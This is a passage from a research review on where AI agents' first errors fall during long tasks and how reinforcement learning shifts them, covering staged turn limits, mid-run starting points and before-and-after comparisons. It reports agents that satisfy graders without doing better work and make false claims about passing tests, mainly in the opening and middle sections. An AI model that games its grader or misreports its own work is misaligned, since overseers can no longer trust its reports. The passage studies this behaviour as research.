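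An agent can also learn to satisfy the grader without doing better work. *The Horizon Gap* reports that models trained to grade steps tend to reward steps that look plausible unless something checks whether they are correct. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that good grades are hard to get for agents because human labels cost too much and nobody can replay a run from before an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

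Oh and colleagues instead score each action by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the same model before training. They use the scores to choose between finished attempts and to locate errors, not to train agents. Averaging the scores by step number could show where in a run training changed the agent's choices most, but not whether the new choices were better.

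### Making runs longer as the agent improves

Some developers train the early steps first. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) starts training with a low limit on turns and raises it in stages. In preliminary experiments, agents that started with a high limit fell into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and training often collapsed. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses a similar schedule for research agents because extra turns early in training mostly make failed runs longer.

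A low turn limit can help only if the agent can finish some tasks within it. With a limit of 10 turns, the agent in the example would never complete the 50-step task, but it would complete 35 percent of 10-step tasks. The schedule postpones training on the late steps until the agent has learned to search and use its tools. How well the agent learns the late steps depends on how long training continues at the higher limits.

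Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, automatically adjust the limit to the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful runs. In their tests, raising a fixed limit eventually stopped improving the success rate. Their method achieved the best success rates with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and used up to 25 percent fewer tokens. But because the limit depends on successful runs, the longest tasks can't raise it if the agent never completes them, and the steps they require may get little training. How developers score runs that reach the limit also matters.

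### Starting in the middle of a run

Developers can also train late steps directly by starting the agent partway through a task. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, R³, which starts the agent at intermediate states of correct demonstrations and moves the starting point backwards as training goes on, so the agent practises the end of the task first. In the 50-step example, an agent placed at step 41 of an error-free run would succeed 35 percent of the time, and 97 percent of groups would contain both successes and failures, compared with 4 percent of groups when the agent starts from the beginning.

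Tian and colleagues instead choose starting points just before the agent's own errors. To find these errors, they had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempt 2,017 terminal tasks twice each. A larger model judged each step before the agent could carry it out. If it judged that a step made failure more likely, it also acted as a teacher by writing a replacement, and the run continued from there. Without these corrections, an error at step 3 might have ruined the run and hidden any weakness the agent had at step 30.

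This search found 12,746 wrong steps, about six per task. Eight recurring types, such as false claims about tests, accounted for 52 percent of them. Tian and colleagues selected 640 points just before errors of these types and tried to recreate each one by rerunning the recorded commands. They kept the 219 where every command produced exactly the same output as before. Recovery training starts after an error, but here the agent started before it and made 16 attempts from each point. Each attempt earned a reward only if its work passed the tests and a judge found that its first five steps avoided the error.

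The table shows the effect of adding each part of the method to ordinary reinforcement learning on 189 tasks. Terminal-Bench Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are sets of test tasks.

| Training method | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, random tasks | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Outcome reward, tasks where the recurring errors occur | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Same tasks, starting just before an error | 45.3% | 18.0% |
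| Same starting points, with a reward for avoiding the error | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Choosing tasks where the recurring errors occur made training less effective, apparently because these tasks were harder. The share of groups in which every run failed rose from 27 to 43 percent. Starting just before an error added 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, but the result was only 1.9 points better than ordinary training on random tasks. Most of that advantage came from the reward for avoiding the error. Tian and colleagues trained each version once and used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which checkpoint to report, so the scores on that benchmark may be somewhat inflated.

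They also returned the models to unseen points where the original model had made one of these errors. False claims about tests fell from 26.7 percent of attempts to 8.1 percent. TMax-4B learned from outcome rewards alone, on a much larger pool of tasks. Its false claims about tests fell only to 22.5 percent, although its commands that couldn't run fell below 1 percent.

An outcome reward should work better on broken commands than on false claims about tests, because an agent that claims success without checking still gets the full reward if its work happens to be right. These false claims presumably come mostly near the end of a run, so this is a hint that outcome rewards can leave some late errors in place. But the comparison is by type of error, not by step, and covers only 20 starting points per type.

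The method may also reach fewer late steps than it seems to. Tian and colleagues discarded two thirds of their starting points because a command gave a different output when rerun, and a later starting point has more commands before it that can differ. If each command had a 95 percent chance of giving the same output, 60 percent of starting points after 10 commands would pass the check, but only 13 percent of those after 40.

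Finding and correcting errors during a run could also help researchers measure how training affects late steps, which untrained agents rarely reach without an error. If a judge found every wrong step and a teacher replaced it with a sound one, every attempt would reach the late steps free of earlier errors. Researchers could then compare error rates at those steps before and after training, provided the judge was as accurate late in a run as early on.

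## What changes when the same agent is compared before and after training

Only one published study appears to report where the first error occurs in the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and it isn't about agents. Its model answers questions by linking two to five facts, without tools or a chance to repair mistakes. Similar comparisons for agents may exist, since *ARCHER* (2026) defines a measure of this kind for small models that call tools. The other before-and-after evidence on agents covers the kinds of error they make or how well they recover, not the steps where they go wrong.

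### Chains of two to five facts

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on facts about fictional people. The model had memorised some of the facts in training and had to read others in a text that came with the question. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. To answer, the model has to combine what it reads with what it remembers. Each link in this chain of facts is called a hop.

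The researchers first trained two versions of the model by imitation. One learned reading and recall as separate skills, and the other learned directly from questions that mixed them. Both then went through reinforcement learning on mixed questions, with a reward only for a correct final answer. To locate errors, the researchers took the questions that a version got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning and found the first hop where its written reasoning differed from the correct chain.

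| Training so far | Position of first error | Errors in reading | Errors in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 18.5% | 86% | 14% |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 30% | 70% |
| Mixed questions | 54.5% | 90% | 10% |
| Mixed questions, then reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 86% | 14% |

After reinforcement learning, the version that had learned the skills separately went from early reading errors to late recall errors. In the other version, the first error came slightly earlier and its type hardly changed. Both had the same kind of reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make failures happen later.

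The version whose errors moved later also improved more. In one set of runs, its accuracy on questions with unfamiliar link types rose from 22 to 51 percent, while the other version's rose from 26 to 33 percent.

A judge that places errors too late is an unlikely explanation for the shift, because the researchers had the correct chain for every question.

### How position was calculated

The paper gives no formula for position, and the meaning of 71.8 percent depends on which formula the researchers used. The table compares three natural ones, where k is the hop with the first error and L is the number of hops. Its last column gives the average position if first errors were equally common at every hop. That average uses the mix of lengths in the training data, where about half the questions have two hops and 5 percent have five.

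| Formula | Error at the first hop | Error at the last hop | Average for an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| k / L | 20–50% | 100% | 70% |
| (k − 1) / L | 0% | 50–80% | 30% |
| (k − 1) / (L − 1) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first formula can't give a value below 20 percent, but the paper reports 18.5 percent. Under that formula, an even spread of errors would produce almost exactly 71.8 percent, so there would be no concentration of late errors to explain.

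The other two formulas conflict with a different statement in the paper. Cheng and colleagues write that the version trained only on mixed questions made 62 percent of its errors at the first hop. Those errors would all have a position of zero, so the average position could be at most 38 percent, but the paper reports 54.5 percent. "First hop" may mean the first hop that required reading, or the researchers may have measured position in the text of the answer instead of in hops.

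The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence. The direction of the shift is better supported, because the paper also describes the late errors as typically occurring at the final hop.

Accuracy on chains of different lengths gives this some independent support. After being trained on the separate skills and then with reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered 75 percent of two-hop questions that combined familiar links in new ways. If errors were equally likely at every hop, it would have answered 49 percent of five-hop questions correctly, but it answered 67 percent. We would expect a small drop like this if most of the risk of error lay in one hop, such as the last, however long the chain was.

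On questions with unfamiliar links, accuracy fell from 60 percent at two hops to 30 percent at five. This is close to the 28 percent expected if the agent were equally likely to fail at every hop, so failures may not be concentrated in late hops for all questions. All these comparisons are rough because the data contain few five-hop questions.

### Errors hidden behind earlier errors

Comparing the same questions before and after training rules out a change in the mix of easy and hard questions as the cause of any shift.

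The drawback is that the comparison leaves out every question that training fixed. In the runs mentioned above, the version with separate skills got about 74 percent of test questions wrong before reinforcement learning and 29 percent afterwards. If the error analysis used a similar model, it left out at least 60 percent of the questions that the model got wrong before training.

The shift could also come entirely from more chains reaching the last hop without an error. Suppose that every question requires the model to read one fact and then recall another, and that the model doesn't know 30 percent of the facts it has to recall. Reinforcement learning cuts its reading error rate from 70 to 5 percent but teaches it none of the missing facts. Among the questions it gets wrong both before and after training, the share with a first error at the recall hop rises from 28 to 88 percent. The share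 rises because reading errors, which used to come first and hide many of the recall failures, are now rare.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how many chains reached each hop without an error, so we can't tell whether recall itself got better or worse. For a model that already has the component skills, their result favours the second candidate answer, that training mainly removes early errors. It is not evidence that the late hops became less reliable.

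The errors that remain also make sense, because rewarding correct answers can teach a model to read more carefully but presumably can't teach it a fact about a person who never comes up in the training questions. The late steps of an agent's task often depend instead on skills that practice can improve, such as checking finished work or repairing a file, so there is no general reason to expect the same late bottleneck in agents.

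### Agents that finish sooner

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks (2026)* compares a coding agent's performance on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the agent failed 83 runs on one set of programming tasks, and most were near misses. The median failed run passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested change, and 84 percent of the failures broke none of the tests of existing behavior.

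A near miss isn't necessarily a late failure, because the agent may have overlooked a requirement when it first read the task. On tasks that only the trained agent solved, one improvement was that, before editing anything, it worked out what had to change and what had to keep working. This habit prevents early errors, which again fits the second answer.

These newly solved tasks are also a selected group, because they include only failures that training fixed. The question-answering study covers only failures that training did not fix. Neither group includes tasks that the model solved before training but failed afterwards, where new errors would be easiest to see.

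The coding agent's median run also fell from 150 steps before training to 98 after it on the programming tasks, and from 102 to 78 on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. The shorter runs alone would move an error at step 60 from 40 to 61 percent of the way through the median programming run.

A judge that marks the error late by the same number of steps for both versions would add to the distortion, because the same delay is a larger share of a shorter run. In 60 runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the point of no return came a median of 19 steps after the decisive step. A judge that marked the point of no return instead of the decisive step would shift the error by 13 percent of a 150-step run and 19 percent of a 98-step run.

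Starting both versions from the same point avoids these problems, as Tian and colleagues did when they tested their terminal agent at unseen points. The trained model repeated the measured errors 43 to 57 percent less often than the earlier version, depending on which of two language models judged the attempts. More runs surviving to that point can't explain the drop, because both versions start with the same history and files. Run length doesn't affect the comparison either, and a judge that reads only the next few steps can place an error only slightly too late.

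This is the best design among the agent studies for measuring how training changes the hazard. To compare positions, Tian and colleagues would need to sort their starting points by step number and calculate the reduction separately for early and late points. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of error they targeted in training.

### An estimate from turns

In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter agent through 72 reinforcement learning updates. In each task, a user makes several requests one after another, such as moving a file and then resolving a support ticket. The researchers labelled each turn using fixed rules that checked the agent's tool calls and the resulting state. The table compares the first 12 updates with the last 12, with 3,072 runs in each group.

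| | First 12 updates | Last 12 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 25.1% | 54.1% |
| Turns passed | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| Turns that left the wrong state | 4,148 | 2,296 |
| Turns with the right state but a wrong response | 684 | 251 |
| Turns with no tool call where the task required one | 1,240 | 866 |
| Turns with a tool call where the task required none | 1,229 | 1,254 |

Hu and colleagues sort the errors by type, not position, but their totals allow a rough estimate of where runs went wrong. If successful runs passed every turn, failed runs passed about 28 percent of their turns at the start of training and 34 percent at the end. If an error also spoils every later turn, as a missing file might, these percentages are also how far failed runs got before their first error.

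The counts work out to nearly four turns per run that required a tool call. If first errors were spread evenly over four such turns, an agent would complete an average of 37.5 percent of them before its first error, because the possible values are 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent. The estimated position of the first error moved later after training but did not pass that average.

The totals fit a model with the same chance of a first error at every turn surprisingly well. If that chance is 29 percent at each of four turns, 25 percent of runs succeed and the agent passes 45 percent of turns. Lowering it to 14 percent raises success to 54 percent and turns passed to 69 percent, almost exactly the figures at the end of training. Removing errors only from the first two turns would raise success to at most 50 percent, which is not enough to match the rate at the end of training.

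This favours the first answer, that training lowers errors evenly, and it agrees with the Weibull fits across model generations. But the estimate depends on errors lasting until the end of the run. If agents often recovered, or if some tasks were much harder than others, different hazard patterns could produce the same totals.

Each group of 12 updates used 384 prompts from a pool of 400 tasks, so the mix of tasks can't have changed much and probably doesn't explain the difference after training. Fixed rules assigned the labels, so the difference doesn't come from a judge that tends to place errors late. However, the agent had practised on these same tasks, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with them. In the main experiment, a separately trained version of the agent solved only 40 percent of tasks it had not seen.

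### Errors that training leaves alone

The agent made unnecessary tool calls about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, but their share of all errors rose from 17 to 27 percent because other errors became rarer. A table of shares would make unnecessary calls look like a growing problem, and it can do the same for late errors.

The reward may explain why these calls persisted. At the end of training, 36 percent of runs had no labelled error but 54 percent succeeded, so at least a third of the successful runs earned the full reward despite containing an error.

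Hu and colleagues' method may have made this worse. It multiplies a run's advantage by a number that depends on the run's errors, and unnecessary calls start with the highest multiplier. This increases the penalty for a failed run with such calls, but it also increases the credit for a successful one.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the causes of failure changed during training. They trained Qwen3-4B together with a critic model that read the agent's attempts and suggested improvements. They then ran three versions of the agent from each of the early, middle and late phases of training on the same test tasks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure.

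The typical causes of failure changed substantially after training in simulated online shopping and open-domain search. They changed less in household tasks and science experiments, and some errors persisted.

The critic's advice also became more specific. In the shopping tasks, general guidance fell from 62 to 9 percent of its comments, while comments on precise errors or decisions rose from 13 to 42 percent. The science tasks followed a similar pattern. The researchers read some of the runs and found that early versions of the agent struggled with basic interaction, while later ones had more trouble with planning and long chains of reasoning.

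This is good evidence that training doesn't reduce every kind of error by the same proportion. It is weaker evidence about where in a task errors occur, because an agent can format a command wrongly at any step and a bad plan often comes at the start. The critic was also learning, so its comments might have become more precise even if the agent's errors had stayed the same.

The tasks that the agent still failed after training may have been harder, which could also explain much of the change. By the end of training, the agent solved 91 percent of the household tasks, and the other 9 percent probably always required more planning. Li and colleagues used the same test tasks in every phase, but they compared only the failed runs, which could come from different tasks in each phase. Comparing the causes only on tasks that the agent failed in all three phases would help separate the two explanations.

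The problem is greater in *SENTINEL (2026)*, where the training system creates new tasks aimed at the agent's current weaknesses. Early in training, the agent often omits a required action. In later rounds, it more often knows the right final action but doesn't ask the user to confirm it first. A missing confirmation comes just before an action, probably late in a run, so this shift weakly supports the third answer. But because the system also changed the tasks, the same shift could appear even if the agent's chance of forgetting a confirmation stayed the same.

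### Errors that training creates

Training can also make an error more common for a while. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. The robot succeeded in 14 of 100 test runs after imitation learning and in 84 after 64 rounds of reinforcement learning.

The improvement was not steady. In rounds 11 to 20, fewer than 5 of the 100 test runs had a runtime error, a crash while the program is running. The number then climbed to between 63 and 69 in rounds 24 to 32, and success fell from 40 to 34 runs. By round 64, it had dropped to 14.

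Dai and colleagues attribute the surge to a feedback loop. When a program crashed, the error message stayed in the model's context and influenced the next program. Some runs crashed several times and still completed the task, so reinforcement learning rewarded the habits that had led to the crashes. The reward subtracted only 0.05 for each crash. A run that succeeded after three crashes scored 0.85, while no failed run could score above zero.

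This result is less hopeful than the one from Qwen3's reasoning models, where errors in the history no longer caused further errors. Reinforcement learning may make errors less likely to cause further errors in some settings and more likely to in others. The explanation is plausible, but Dai and colleagues trained the model only once and didn't test the effect of removing the error messages.

In their tests, each run could use up to 2,000 robot movements and 150 calls to the model. After imitation, 85 of the 86 failed runs used up the movements. After reinforcement learning, 13 of the 16 failed runs used up the calls. The share of failures that ended at a limit therefore fell from 99 to 81 percent, contrary to the third answer's prediction, although the type of limit changed.

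The runtime errors are a stronger hint that the last failures involved attempts at repair. If the 14 runs with runtime errors in round 64 all failed, at least 11 of the 16 failed runs both had a runtime error and used all 150 calls. We would expect this from a model that keeps writing new programs in response to its own error messages. After imitation, only 5 failed runs ended in a program error of any kind.

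However, a run that uses up its movements early can't go on to use up its calls, so the earlier model might have got stuck in the same way if its movements had lasted longer. Dai and colleagues report results from the round with the best test score, which may make the trained model look somewhat better than it is. A run that ends in repeated crashes may have gone wrong at its first program, but the type of failure doesn't show where the problem began.

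The conclusion depended on which training rounds were compared. Comparing rounds 15 and 30 would have suggested that reinforcement learning made the model's programs crash, while comparing rounds 30 and 64 would have suggested that it fixed the crashes. The problem could not be detected early from the success rate, which kept rising through round 26 even as crashes became more common.
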